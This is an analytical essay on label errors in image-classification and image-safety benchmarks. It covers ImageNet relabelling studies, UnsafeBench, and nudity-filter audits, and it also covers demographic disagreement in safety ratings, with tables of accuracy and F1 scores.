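### Thirteen models under old and new labels

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals as too difficult for non-experts. Trained annotators marked every ImageNet class they could find in each image. Of these images, 18,071 had one valid label, 11,834 had several and 1,345 had none.

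Under the new labels, a prediction is correct if it matches any valid label for the image. One picture, originally labelled "sunglasses", also shows a T-shirt and a bubble, so a classifier that answers "T-shirt" is also right. Classes that people can't tell apart, such as laptop and notebook, count as the same class under both sets of labels. If an image has no valid label, every prediction counts as correct.

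The team tested thirteen models. EVA-02 and two versions of EfficientNet are supervised classifiers, trained on ImageNet's labelled training pictures. Most of the others are vision-language models, trained mainly on pictures and text from elsewhere. SigLIP 2 compares an image with each class name and picks the closest, while GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, and its open competitors write an answer. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the rank among the thirteen in brackets. The last column covers the 1,894 images whose only valid label differs from the original.

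| Model | Old labels | New labels | Contradicted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 90.13 (1) | 90.04 (1) | 26.82 (12) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.17 (2) | 88.91 (2) | 27.24 (10) |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 85.28 (3) | 86.53 (5) | 28.56 (9) |
| SigLIP 2 so400M | 83.30 (6) | 86.83 (4) | 35.32 (7) |
| GPT-4o | 76.40 (9) | 82.36 (9) | 38.28 (2) |
| Qwen3-VL | 68.74 (10) | 76.68 (10) | 37.91 (3) |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.31 (11) | 72.57 (11) | 39.02 (1) |
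| PaliGemma 2 | 37.11 (13) | 47.94 (13) | 24.76 (13) |

The ranking on all 31,250 images stays mostly the same. The top two and bottom six models keep their places, while between third and seventh, EfficientNetV2-XL drops two places and SigLIP 2 so400M gains two. GPT-4o gains six points without passing another model, but its gap to EVA-02 narrows from 13.7 points to 7.7.

The models' order nearly reverses on the contradicted images. Excluding PaliGemma 2, which is last on everything, the rank correlation with the old-label ranking is about −0.9. This is partly because the subset contains only images where the new label contradicts the old one, so a model that repeats old labels will do badly. The ranking on this subset is therefore good evidence of which models repeat old labels, but not of which model is best.

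### When label errors keep the order and when they don't

Suppose each image has a yes/no label that is wrong with probability e, and a classifier is right with probability a. If the two kinds of error are independent, the classifier matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

Every gap shrinks by the factor 1 − 2e. In the earlier example with 1,000 images, e was 0.104, so the gap between the two classifiers narrowed from 50 images to 40. The classifiers keep the same order as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. With 1,000 classes, the second term is close to zero because two independent wrong answers rarely match. The measured accuracy is then close to a(1 − e), which also keeps the order.

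According to the new labels, the original ImageNet label is valid for 26,933 of the 31,250 images, or 86.2%. If a classifier's mistakes were unrelated to the label errors, it could match the original labels on little more than 86.2% of images. EVA-02 matched them on 90.13%, so it must often have given the same wrong answer as the label.

Kisel and colleagues report the share of images that each model gets right under both sets of labels, so we can work out how often a model repeated a label that the annotators rejected. EVA-02 got 84.37% of the images right under both sets. It got another 5.76% (1,800 images) right only under the old labels, which means the old label is no longer valid for any of them. The annotators replaced the old label on 2,972 images (the 1,894 in the table and 1,078 with several new labels), so EVA-02 repeated the rejected label on 61% of them. The figure is 55% for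 EfficientNetV2-XL, 46% for SigLIP 2 so400M and 38% for GPT-4o.

The same figures split each model's change in score into parts, in percentage points.

| Model | Lost by repeating a rejected label | Gained by matching a replacement | Gained from extra labels or no valid label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | −5.8 | +2.7 | +3.0 | −0.1 |
| EfficientNetV2-XL | −5.2 | +2.7 | +3.8 | +1.3 |
| SigLIP 2 so400M | −4.4 | +3.4 | +4.5 | +3.5 |
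| GPT-4o | −3.6 | +3.6 | +6.0 | +6.0 |

Kisel and colleagues attribute much of GPT-4o's apparent weakness to noisy labels and flawed testing. The breakdown suggests a narrower role for labels. GPT-4o had no net gain on the images whose label the annotators replaced. Its six-point gain comes from images where the old label is still valid but others are now accepted too, and from images where any answer counts as correct.

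Supervised classifiers gain less from the any-valid-label rule because they had already learned which of several objects ImageNet tends to name. Beyer and colleagues calculated that a classifier choosing at random among the valid labels would match the official label on about 30% of "desktop computer" images, which usually also show a monitor and a keyboard. Two of the leading classifiers matched it 71% of the time. Tsipras and colleagues report a similar pattern for the pickelhaube, a spiked German helmet. Annotators tend to name the military uniform as the main object in these pictures, but the classifiers still answer "pickelhaube". They have probably learned that pictures with military uniforms often carry that label, which raises their ImageNet score but may not help elsewhere.

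DINOv3, a network that learns from images without labels, allows a rough check of whether ImageNet's training labels are responsible. Kisel and colleagues tested it in two forms. The form that compares the image with class names, as SigLIP 2 does, gained 4.1 points from the relabelling and got 36% of the contradicted images right. The form that uses the labels of the 11 most similar ImageNet training pictures gained 1.4 points and got 27% right, much like the supervised classifiers. The second form is also a much larger network, so the use of ImageNet labels isn't the only difference between them, but greater size would not normally make a model worse at this.

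### How far to trust the new labels

These comparisons assume that the new labels are correct, but they may not be. Annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions while labelling, because nobody can keep 1,000 classes in mind, and Kisel and colleagues concede that this may introduce bias. In the follow-up by Volkov and colleagues, the predictions initially came from OpenCLIP, which works much like SigLIP 2. If the earlier project also used OpenCLIP, any bias would have favoured SigLIP 2 over EfficientNetV2-XL. Those two models are only 0.3 points apart on the new labels, a difference of about 94 images.

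The rule for images without a valid label is also generous, because it marks every model correct on those images, which make up 4.3% of the test. This most helps models that had matched few of the old labels there. Volkov and colleagues excluded such images when they extended the relabelling to all 1,000 classes. Among the ten models in that test, EfficientNetV2-XL still fell from third to fifth and SigLIP 2 so400M still rose from sixth to fourth. GPT-5.4, a newer OpenAI model, gained 5.1 points and EVA-02 gained 0.05. So the rule does not explain the shifts, though this result comes from the same research group and is not an independent check.

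The most serious doubt comes from Kisel and colleagues' own second pass. Annotators rechecked the 2,972 images with replaced labels, choosing from four candidates without being told the source of each: the old label, the new label, and the answers of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. GPT-4o had disagreed with the new label on about 990 of the 1,894 single-label images. In 52.6% of these cases the annotators accepted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside a label of their own, and in 50.6% they rejected their first label entirely.

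That makes about 500 wrong labels, or a quarter of the images behind the near reversal. The scores in the table above use the labels from before this correction. GPT-4o's accuracy on the single-label images rose from 34% to 55% when the team scored it against the corrected labels, so the reversal might well be sharper with better labels. But GPT-4o supplied one of the four candidate labels, and no supervised classifier supplied any. An annotator who is unsure between two species of fish, for example, may choose whichever plausible name is on the screen.

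Volkov and colleagues then made this kind of help part of their method. In their checking phase, annotators see proposals from the earlier study's text-writing models. They argue that people and models together label better than either alone, which may be true, but they also test such models on the resulting labels, including Qwen3-VL, which was in the earlier study. They acknowledge that the suggestions may influence annotators, even though the tool hides which model made them.

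Labels made by other groups offer a partial check. Volkov and colleagues scored EVA-02 and GPT-5.4 against ReaL, the labels of Tsipras and colleagues, and a 2020 set by Vaishaal Shankar and colleagues. The sets cover different numbers of images, but each model's score under the original labels is almost the same on all of these subsets, so scores are roughly comparable across the sets.

| Labels | Images scored | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 | Lead of EVA-02 |
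|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50,000 | 90.73 | 71.32 | 19.4 |
| Shankar and colleagues | 19,549 | 96.34 | 78.20 | 18.1 |
| ReaL | 46,837 | 91.39 | 77.53 | 13.9 |
| Volkov and colleagues | 48,114 | 91.38 | 77.64 | 13.7 |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 9,684 | 84.70 | 73.85 | 10.9 |

EVA-02 is ahead under every set of labels, but its lead shrinks under every relabelling. The drop ranges from about one point to more than eight, evidently depending on who did the relabelling. The relabelled sets disagree a good deal. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had been checked in more than one study, and that only 33% of the validation set had identical labels in every study that checked it.

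EVA-02's score probably drops on the labels of Tsipras and colleagues because their annotators were untrained and, as the researchers warn, could not reliably tell one dog breed from another. A classifier that identifies the breed correctly is marked wrong when the annotators chose a different one.

### When laypeople are wrong together

Voting doesn't fix errors of that kind, because most laypeople make the same mistake.

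The black-footed ferret is an endangered and mostly nocturnal animal that few people have photographed. A web search for it apparently returned mainly pet ferrets, and ImageNet's workers confirmed them as black-footed ferrets. Luccioni and Rolnick's experts found 98% of the labels in this class wrong. The expert whom Kisel and colleagues hired for their 2024 paper found one black-footed ferret among the 50 images.

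Class names can also mislead annotators. "Kit fox" is a species, but a kit is also a young fox of any species, and 92% of the images in that class show young foxes of other species. "Leaf beetle" refers to one family of beetles, but 52% of the images in that class are wrong, mostly because they show other beetles sitting on leaves. Majority voting does not correct these errors when the workers all misread the name in the same way.

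Kisel and colleagues tested whether this affects the ranking by using the 2024 expert's labels for 159 images from four classes of the weasel family, the kind of animal they had left out of the main relabelling. The original labels are right on 70% of these images. Scored against the original labels, EVA-02 got 117 images right, the largest version of SigLIP 2 got 108 and GPT-4o got 102. Against the expert's labels, SigLIP 2 got 146, GPT-4o 134 and EVA-02 128, so EVA-02 fell from first to last.

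GPT-4o's lead of six images over EVA-02 could easily be chance, but SigLIP 2's lead of 18 is harder to attribute to chance. The result also depends on a single expert, and experts disagree. Luccioni and Rolnick's annotators, nearly all of whom worked in groups of two or three on the same animals, reached an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72.

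## Unsafe images from the web: UnsafeBench

Whether a picture is unsafe depends on a written policy and on how people read it, so nobody can settle the question the way a zoologist can settle whether an animal is a black-footed ferret. In *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) labelled about 10,000 images under one such policy and tested eight classifiers on them. Half of the images come from the web and half from AI image generators. The figures here come from the version published at the CCS security conference in 2025, except for the numbers of safe and unsafe images in each category, which appear only in the preprint (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024). The totals are identical in both versions.

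### From keywords to labels

OpenAI wrote the policy in 2022 for its image generator DALL·E. It has 11 categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual, shocking, illegal activity, deception, political, health and spam. Some are much broader than what most people would call unsafe. "Political" includes ballot boxes and protests, for example, because OpenAI did not want people to generate campaign material.

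Qu and colleagues split the definitions into short phrases and had a language model suggest ten more examples for each category, such as "swastika" for hate. They used the resulting 158 keywords to search LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images from web pages, and Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated images, mostly from Stable Diffusion. After removing duplicates, they had 12,932 images.

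Two of the researchers independently marked each image as safe, unsafe or "not applicable", a label mainly for blurry pictures and illegible text. A third researcher labelled only the images on which the first two disagreed, and the majority label became the ground truth. Each unsafe image then got a single category, the one it violated most.

| | Web (LAION-5B) | AI-generated (Lexica) | All |
|---|---|---|---|
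| Safe | 3,228 | 2,870 | 6,098 |
| Unsafe | 1,832 | 2,216 | 4,048 |
| Not applicable | 755 | 2,031 | 2,786 |
| Total | 5,815 | 7,117 | 12,932 |

### How realistic the test is

The web images come from real web pages, but the mix is very different from what a platform receives. After Qu and colleagues dropped the "not applicable" images, 36% of the web images were unsafe. The safe ones are unusual too, since they also turned up in searches for unsafe content. The researchers acknowledge that this makes the test harder than one with pictures of cats and dogs, and they did it on purpose to get borderline cases. A classifier's false alarm rate is therefore probably much higher on UnsafeBench than it would be on a social media feed.

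The search may inflate measured recall, though, because it leaves out unsafe images that none of the 158 keywords describes, and classifiers may well miss such images more often.

Keyword searches can also produce wrong labels if nobody checks the results. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VMODA*, reviewed several older test sets for image moderation. In a set of 1,305 pictures that supposedly showed blood, their system passed 43 as harmless, and the researchers judged 30 of those to be harmless too. Many of the mislabelled pictures showed red paint or horror themes. The publishers of the older sets blamed keyword matching for some of these errors. UnsafeBench should have fewer of them because two people looked at every image.

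The dropped images make up 13% of the web images and 29% of the AI-generated ones. UnsafeBench does not test the classifiers on these images, although a moderation system still has to handle images such as blurry screenshots.

### Two values of kappa

Fleiss' kappa for these labels is 0.47 in the preprint and 0.697 in the published version, which raises agreement from "moderate" to "substantial" on the usual scale. The label counts are the same in both versions, and Qu and colleagues don't explain the change in kappa.

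The published version also gives an agreement percentage of 0.780, which is inconsistent with a kappa of 0.697. With three possible answers, chance agreement is at least one third, because it is the sum of the squared vote shares, which is smallest when the shares are equal. If observed agreement is 0.78, kappa can be at most (0.78 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.67.

The selective third vote may explain some of the confusion. When the first two annotators disagree, a third vote for either side raises agreement on that image from 0 to 1/3. When the first two agree, the third annotator, who might have disagreed, doesn't vote. Counting the third votes can therefore only raise average agreement.

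Suppose the first two annotators agreed on 67% of the images. The final labels imply a chance agreement of about 0.367, so their kappa would be (0.67 − 0.367)/(1 − 0.367) = 0.48, close to the preprint's value. Including the third votes would raise agreement to 0.67 + 0.33/3 = 0.78, as in the published version, and kappa to 0.65. This explanation is a guess and doesn't produce 0.697, but it suggests that the lower value better describes how far two people agreed.

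Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree doesn't change the labels, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree. The paper gives no rule for images that have no majority because all three annotators chose different answers. If the 67% figure is about right, about a third of the labels come from a split vote.

Also, the kappa of 0.47 measures agreement on three labels (safe, unsafe and "not applicable"), whereas the classifiers only had to separate safe from unsafe after the "not applicable" images were discarded. If most of the disagreements were about which images to discard, the test labels are more reliable than 0.47 suggests.

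### A results table with blanks

Five of the eight classifiers are conventional, built for particular kinds of content. Q16 detects "morally negative" images and covers nine of the 11 categories. MultiHeaded covers five. NSFW_Detector, which the makers of LAION use, covers sexual content and harassment. SD_Filter, the filter built into Stable Diffusion, and NudeNet have scores only for sexual content. The other three are the vision-language models GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, which Qu and colleagues assume can handle every category. They asked each of these models about every image with three prompts and took the majority answer. They counted refusals as "unsafe".

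The researchers calculated F1 for each classifier in each category it covers and left the other cells blank. Of the 88 cells, 37 are blank, and no category has a score for all eight classifiers. This is fair to narrow classifiers such as NudeNet, which wasn't built to recognize swastikas, but it means that nobody can rank all eight. A chart in the paper shows an overall F1 on web images of 0.83 for SD_Filter and 0.71 for GPT-4V, but SD_Filter's score covers only sexual images, where GPT-4V does better (0.866 against 0.833). Filling the blanks with zeros would have the opposite fault and put every specialist at the bottom.

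Two classifiers can still be compared on the categories they share. GPT-4V beats Q16 in seven of their nine. It has the best F1, or ties for it, in every category except hate and health. (The paper's text names the exceptions as hate and deception, but the scores don't support this.) GPT-4V's overall F1 also depends on the prompt. It was 0.61 when the prompt only asked whether the image was safe or unsafe, and 0.68 and 0.71 when the prompt included OpenAI's definitions.

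Another way around the blanks is to combine specialists and flag an image if any of them does. Qu and colleagues compared several such combinations with GPT-4V, two commercial filters and three classifiers of their own on UnsafeBench and five other datasets. Their best classifier, a version of LLaVA trained on UnsafeBench images, came first overall with an F1 of 0.836, just ahead of GPT-4V with 0.830. On the UnsafeBench test images its lead was much larger, 0.844 to 0.717. The same three people had found and labelled the training and test images in the same way, which gave it the kind of advantage that supervised classifiers have on ImageNet. A simpler classifier trained on the same images came first of twelve on UnsafeBench, with 0.859, but tenth overall.

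Another problem with the overall score is that three of the five other datasets contain only unsafe images, according to the preprint. False positives are impossible on these sets, so a classifier that flagged every image would get a perfect F1. The combination of all five conventional classifiers scored between 0.938 and 0.999 on these three sets and 0.607 on UnsafeBench.

### Comparing F1 across categories

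Qu and colleagues conclude that classifiers detect sexual and shocking images well but do badly on hate, harassment and self-harm. Those last three categories also have the smallest shares of unsafe images, and F1 tends to be higher where the target class is common. A program that flags every image gets an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), where π is the share of unsafe images, and this is the highest F1 to expect without looking at the images. The preprint gives the counts needed to compare that baseline with the average F1 of the classifiers that cover each category.

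| Category | Unsafe images | F1 from flagging everything | Average F1 of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 16% | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Self-harm | 19% | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Harassment | 22% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Shocking | 52% | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Sexual | 65% | 0.79 | 0.76 |

On sexual images, supposedly one of the easiest categories, the average classifier has a lower F1 score than a baseline that flags every image. Of the seven classifiers, only GPT-4V, with 0.847, clearly beats this baseline. The gain over the baseline is largest for self-harm, but this doesn't prove that classifiers are better at self-harm than at nudity, since the baseline leaves more room for improvement where unsafe images are rare. Still, these comparisons mean that the F1 scores are weak evidence about which categories are hard.

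### Sexual images from the web and from AI

More classifiers cover sexual content than any other category, so it is the best category for checking whether their ranking on web images also holds on AI-generated ones.

| Classifier | F1, web images | Rank | F1, AI-generated images | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 1 | 0.827 | 2 |
| SD_Filter | 0.833 | 2 | 0.727 | 5 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 3 | 0.757 | 4 |
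| NSFW_Detector | 0.783 | 4 | 0.678 | 6 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 5 | 0.815 | 3 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 6 | 0.866 | 1 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 7 | 0.596 | 7 |
| Flagging everything | 0.817 | | 0.757 | |

The ranking mostly changes between the two columns, whose rank correlation is only 0.21. Each column is based on just over 500 images, so differences of a few hundredths could be chance, but LLaVA's rise of 0.19 is too large for that.

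One cause of the change is training data. MultiHeaded's developers trained it on 800 AI-generated pictures, whereas the developers of NudeNet and NSFW_Detector used real ones, and each classifier does better on the kind of image it was trained on. Prevalence also differs, with 69% of the web images in this category unsafe, compared with 61% of the AI-generated ones. The lower prevalence alone reduces the flag-everything baseline by 0.06, so it may account for part of SD_Filter's fall of 0.11. It can't explain LLaVA's rise, for which Qu and colleagues offer no specific reason.

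SD_Filter's fall is odd because it is meant to screen images made by Stable Diffusion, the source of most Lexica images. The filter may have blocked many of the images it can recognize before they reached the gallery, leaving a higher proportion of those it misses.

Qu and colleagues noticed that classifiers often missed unsafe AI images in a painted style or in a grid of several small pictures. To test this, they took real unsafe images that the classifiers had flagged correctly and used Stable Diffusion to give them an increasingly strong oil-painting style. They also rearranged the images into grids. Removing versions whose content had changed left 17 originals and 153 variations. NSFW_Detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally got fewer right as the style grew stronger and the grids larger. The result is plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The sample is small, and because the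 classifiers got every original right, any change in their answers could only lower their scores.

### Hateful images: better F1, more misses

Q16 has the best F1 on hateful images, 0.533, followed by GPT-4V at 0.423. GPT-4V misses only 14.4% of the hateful images, compared with 30.6% for Q16, but its F1 is lower because it also flags 42.5% of the harmless images, compared with 16.6% for Q16. In the preprint, this category has 160 hateful and 830 harmless images.

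| | Q16 | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful images flagged | 111 | 137 |
| Hateful images missed | 49 | 23 |
| Harmless images flagged | 138 | 353 |
| Precision | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Recall | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| F1 | 0.54 | 0.42 |

The F1 for Q16 comes out slightly above the published 0.533, so one of the published figures must be a little wrong. Qu and colleagues also mention 58 hateful images that both classifiers passed as safe, including tattooed swastikas and an antisemitic cartoon. But GPT-4V missed only 23 images in the hate category, so most of the 58 must belong to other categories.

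GPT-4V catches 26 more hateful images than Q16 but raises 215 more false alarms, or about eight per extra catch. Someone who considers a missed hateful image more than eight times as bad as a false alarm should prefer GPT-4V. This might apply to the operator of an image generator, where a false alarm only means that a user has to try again, or to a team that is cleaning a training set and has plenty of images. A platform that deletes flagged posts automatically would prefer Q16, but it would probably not want to use either, since more than half of Q16's flags are wrong. A platform that sends flagged images to human reviewers has to pay for 490 reviews with GPT-4V and 249 with Q16.

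The number of extra false alarms per extra hateful image caught rises as hateful images get rarer. If one image in a hundred were hateful and the error rates stayed the same, GPT-4V would produce about 158 extra false alarms for each extra hateful image it caught. The figure for a normal feed should be lower, because ordinary photographs are easier to recognize as harmless than harmless images returned by a search for hate symbols.

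Qu and colleagues suggest that missing unsafe images may matter more to platforms and model developers than false alarms, yet they chose F1, which weights precision and recall equally. Q16 still scores higher than GPT-4V on F2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision, by 0.62 to 0.61. GPT-4V scores higher on F3, which treats recall as three times as important, by 0.71 to 0.66.

The comparison above uses one setting for each classifier. Q16 compares an image with a "positive" and a "negative" description, so its users could make it stricter. If it then caught 86% of the hateful images with fewer than 353 false alarms, it would be better than GPT-4V for everyone, but the published figures don't show whether it can do this.

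### False alarms on women and on art

All the safe images in UnsafeBench came from searches for unsafe ones, so the benchmark can't be used to measure how often classifiers flag everyday pictures. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, measured this for three classifiers, including the ones that UnsafeBench calls NSFW_Detector and SD_Filter. They used three sets of 11,000 to 12,000 images each and treated every image as safe.

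| Images wrongly flagged | NSFW_Detector | SD_Filter | NSFW-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No people (PASS) | 1 | 131 | 10 |
| Everyday scenes with people (MSCOCO) | 249 | 144 | 49 |
| Web images with people (GCC) | 834 | 520 | 68 |

NSFW_Detector had the fewest false alarms on pictures without people and the most on pictures with people. Most of its errors were on pictures of women. On the web images, it flagged 18.5% of the pictures of women and 0.66% of those of men, while SD_Filter flagged 5.5% and 4.1%. Most of the wrongly flagged pictures of women showed ordinary activities such as sport, eating or posing for a camera. Leu and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influenced the result and found that NSFW_Detector relied mainly on faces, especially women's. SD_Filter also flagged sausages, bananas and doughnuts.

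All three classifiers flagged people with lighter skin more often than people with darker skin, but the researchers advise caution because there were about eight times as many pictures of people with lighter skin. They also had no set of unsafe images, so they couldn't check whether the classifiers with few false alarms simply flag very little. Still, the effect on women matters for the choice between Q16 and GPT-4V above. If a team cleans a training set with an aggressive filter whose false alarms fall mostly on women, the cleaned set will contain too few women.

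*An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers on artworks that social media platforms had removed, on nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on pornography from Reddit.

| Images flagged as unsafe | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography (3,043 images) | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |
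| Removed artworks (143) | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| WikiArt nudes (3,173) | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |

NudeNet is better than OpenNSFW2 on all three sets, so it ranks higher however the errors are weighted. Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble, flags the least art but also misses over a quarter of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive about nudity but no better at recognizing art.

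NudeNet came last on the sexual images in UnsafeBench but caught nearly all the pornography in Riccio and colleagues' study. The two teams may have used different versions of it, but the difference in images probably explains more of the gap. Explicit pornography is much easier to recognize than the borderline pictures that a keyword search finds. The labels also differ. Riccio and colleagues count every artistic nude as safe, whereas Qu and colleagues judge an image by its content whatever its style, so flagging a painted nude can be a false alarm under Riccio and colleagues' labels but correct under Qu and colleagues'.

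Further training on WikiArt nudes and pornography raised all three classifiers above 95% on new images from those two sources, but it didn't help much on the removed artworks. Each retrained classifier passed about 60% of them as safe, which for Private Detector was a drop from 78.5%. CLIP did better when the researchers gave it written descriptions to compare the images with, such as "fine art nudity" and "obscene nudity". It passed 84.7% of the removed artworks but caught only 82.8% of the pornography.

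### Newer classifiers

The models in UnsafeBench are now old. In *KidsNanny*, the company Vartit Technology tested its own product and several newer classifiers on the benchmark's 1,054 sexual images.

| Classifier | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny (full system) | 81.4% | 86.2% |
| LlavaGuard | 80.4% | 84.6% |
| Freepik | 77.0% | 81.1% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 64.8% | 76.7% |
| Flagging everything | 64.8% | 78.6% |

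ShieldGemma 2 has the same accuracy as flagging every image, and a lower F1. Its two scores imply that it flagged about 908 of the 1,054 images, including about 298 of the 371 safe ones. Google's own team had ranked ShieldGemma 2 above LlavaGuard, but it used labels it had rewritten, while Vartit kept the originals. The choice of labels could easily change which of the two models a buyer picks.

FalconsAI, a small classifier in the same test, had the highest precision of the image-only classifiers, 91%, but its recall was low, and it missed more than 59% of the unsafe images. The best newer systems are barely ahead of GPT-4V, which had an F1 of 84.7% on this category.

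Classifiers can score much higher on cleaner data. Bao and colleagues tested commercial services on 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images, as well as on pictures of blood and video frames of school bullying.

| Service | Pornography, accuracy | Blood, share flagged | School bullying, share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 95.2% | 64.1% | 6.0% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 94.4% | 76.0% | 26.7% |
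| Sightengine | 91.9% | 83.4% | 40.7% |

The services' ranking on pornography is exactly reversed on the blood and bullying sets. This is weaker evidence against Microsoft than it looks, because those two sets contain only images that count as violations. A service that flags more images will always score higher on them, and false alarms cannot lower its score.

Bao and colleagues also asked vision-language models the question directly. Refusals accounted for 71% of DeepSeek-VL's errors on the pornography test and 77% of MiniCPM-V's, while GPT-4o never refused and got 92.7% right. The way refusals are scored can therefore also change a model's ranking. Counting them as "unsafe", as UnsafeBench does, raises recall on unsafe images but adds false alarms on safe ones.

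*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) compares a new safety model with about a dozen others, but its tables still have a dash wherever a model doesn't support a task or the published result isn't comparable. The new model's risk score apparently gets a different threshold for each benchmark, while the other models use their built-in decision rules. This gives the new model an advantage it wouldn't have on a platform, where nobody knows which benchmark an incoming image resembles.

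General-purpose models now do at least as well as specialized filters. In *Omni-UBench* (2026), which covers several kinds of media besides images, two of the top three models are general-purpose. The benchmark's balanced score combines safety with how well a model avoids flagging harmless material. The best model, MiMo-V2.5, scores 91.9, and the best specialized filter, OmniGuard-7B, scores 86.0. On safety alone, the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-3B scores higher than OmniGuard-7B (80.3 to 67.1) because it flags a large share of all material, but its balanced score is 32.3.

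## Safety ratings by different groups of people

UnsafeBench's labels record what two or three of its researchers thought of each picture. A deeper objection to majority labels on such questions applies however many people vote. People may disagree about whether a picture is offensive because their experiences or values differ, and a majority label treats the larger group's view as correct and the smaller group's as a mistake. *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* (2026), which describes a system for detecting sexist memes, argues that majority voting erases such disagreement and may silence minority views.

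Adding voters reduces random mistakes, but it also makes a majority vote more likely to hide a smaller group's judgment. Suppose one person in five belongs to a group whose members all find a picture harmful, and nobody else does. A majority of three randomly chosen annotators will call the picture harmful about 10% of the time. A majority of 25 will do so less than 0.1% of the time. Weighting annotators by reliability doesn't help either, because members of the smaller group would get low reliability scores for disagreeing with the majority.

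### 637 annotators and 1,000 generated pictures

*Just a Strange Pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, AIES 2025) studies how people judge the safety of AI-generated pictures. It uses 1,000 pictures from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find innocent-looking prompts that produce unsafe pictures. Annotators saw each picture with its prompt.

The team recruited 637 annotators through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and divided them into 30 groups, one for each combination of gender (two), age band (three) and ethnicity (five). Each annotator rated about 50 pictures from 0 to 4, once for how harmful they found the picture and once for how harmful they thought others would find it. They also marked the kind of harm (bias, sexual content or violence) and left 5,372 optional comments, on about one rating in six.

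Many comments gave reasons that the three categories don't cover. Fear was the most common emotion, with 233 mentions, often for pictures that the annotators had marked as harmless. Red paint upset people who took it for blood. Image quality also mattered, although the instructions didn't mention it. One annotator read a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed the distortion in a different picture as harmless. Some people judged the prompt instead of the picture, writing that the picture was fine but the request was not. The annotators therefore disagreed partly about what they were supposed to judge.

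Every group rated harm to others above harm to themselves, but the size of the gap varied.

| Annotators | Harm to self | Harm to others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.09 | 1.23 | 0.14 |
| East Asian | 0.83 | 1.12 | 0.29 |
| South Asian | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.29 |
| White | 0.70 | 1.04 | 0.34 |
| Latinx | 0.81 | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 | 0.22 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 | 0.36 |

Average ratings differ between ethnic groups by up to 0.39 for harm to self, but by only 0.20 for harm to others. Annotators who are asked only whether a picture is harmful must each decide whether that means harm to themselves or to others.

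Wang and colleagues tested whether the many pictures of women explained why women's ratings differed from men's. Removing the 350 sexual and gender-related pictures barely changed the difference between women's and men's ratings, and removing 200 pictures about race and nationality barely changed the difference between the ratings of White and other annotators. The team doesn't know what explains the differences.

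One picture's prompt involved a racial slur against Black people. Every Black annotator rated the picture "safe", and everyone else rated it "unsafe". With about 32 ratings per picture, that would be roughly six people against 26, so a majority vote would label it "unsafe".

Two other findings are less certain. Wang and colleagues write that annotators were more consistent about harm to themselves than about harm to others, but their agreement scores were higher for harm to others (0.658) than for harm to self (0.568). They also report that comments expressing concern for others, or disgust, were associated with lower agreement. They used GPT-4o to identify these comments, and its F1 scores for the different moral themes were only 0.24 to 0.54 on a set of Reddit posts with human labels.

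### How much of the disagreement follows the groups

Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) published the same ratings as a dataset called DIVE in *Whose View of Safety?*. The paper analyses the ratings differently, but it isn't independent confirmation because the raters and pictures are the same.

Overall agreement among raters in DIVE was only 0.24, on a measure taken from Krippendorff. This is partly because the team deliberately chose pictures that had divided earlier raters. Pictures with two to four "unsafe" votes out of six make up 53% of DIVE, compared with 17% of the original challenge data. Agreement on ordinary pictures should be higher.

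The differences between groups are statistically clear but modest. The probability that a woman rated harm to herself higher than a man rated harm to himself was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.57 for Black annotators compared with White annotators, and 0.503 for the youngest generation compared with the oldest.

Rastogi and colleagues also divided the agreement within each group by the agreement between that group and everyone else. A ratio of 1 means group membership makes no difference. The highest ratio was 1.38, for Black annotators aged 18 to 27, whose agreement was 0.33 with each other and 0.24 with everyone else. Even within this group, agreement was low. The ratio was 0.98 for men and for East Asian annotators. Most of the disagreement in DIVE is between people with the same demographic profile, and a panel balanced by age, gender and ethnicity captures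 only a small part of it.

Still, the make-up of a panel can change the labels. The team simulated panels of five raters from one group and compared them with panels of five from everyone else, 100 times. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, panels of Black, Latinx or South Asian raters flagged 24 to 28 that other panels tended to pass. That is about 6% of the category, and the pictures were picked for being contentious.

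### Carelessness or a different view

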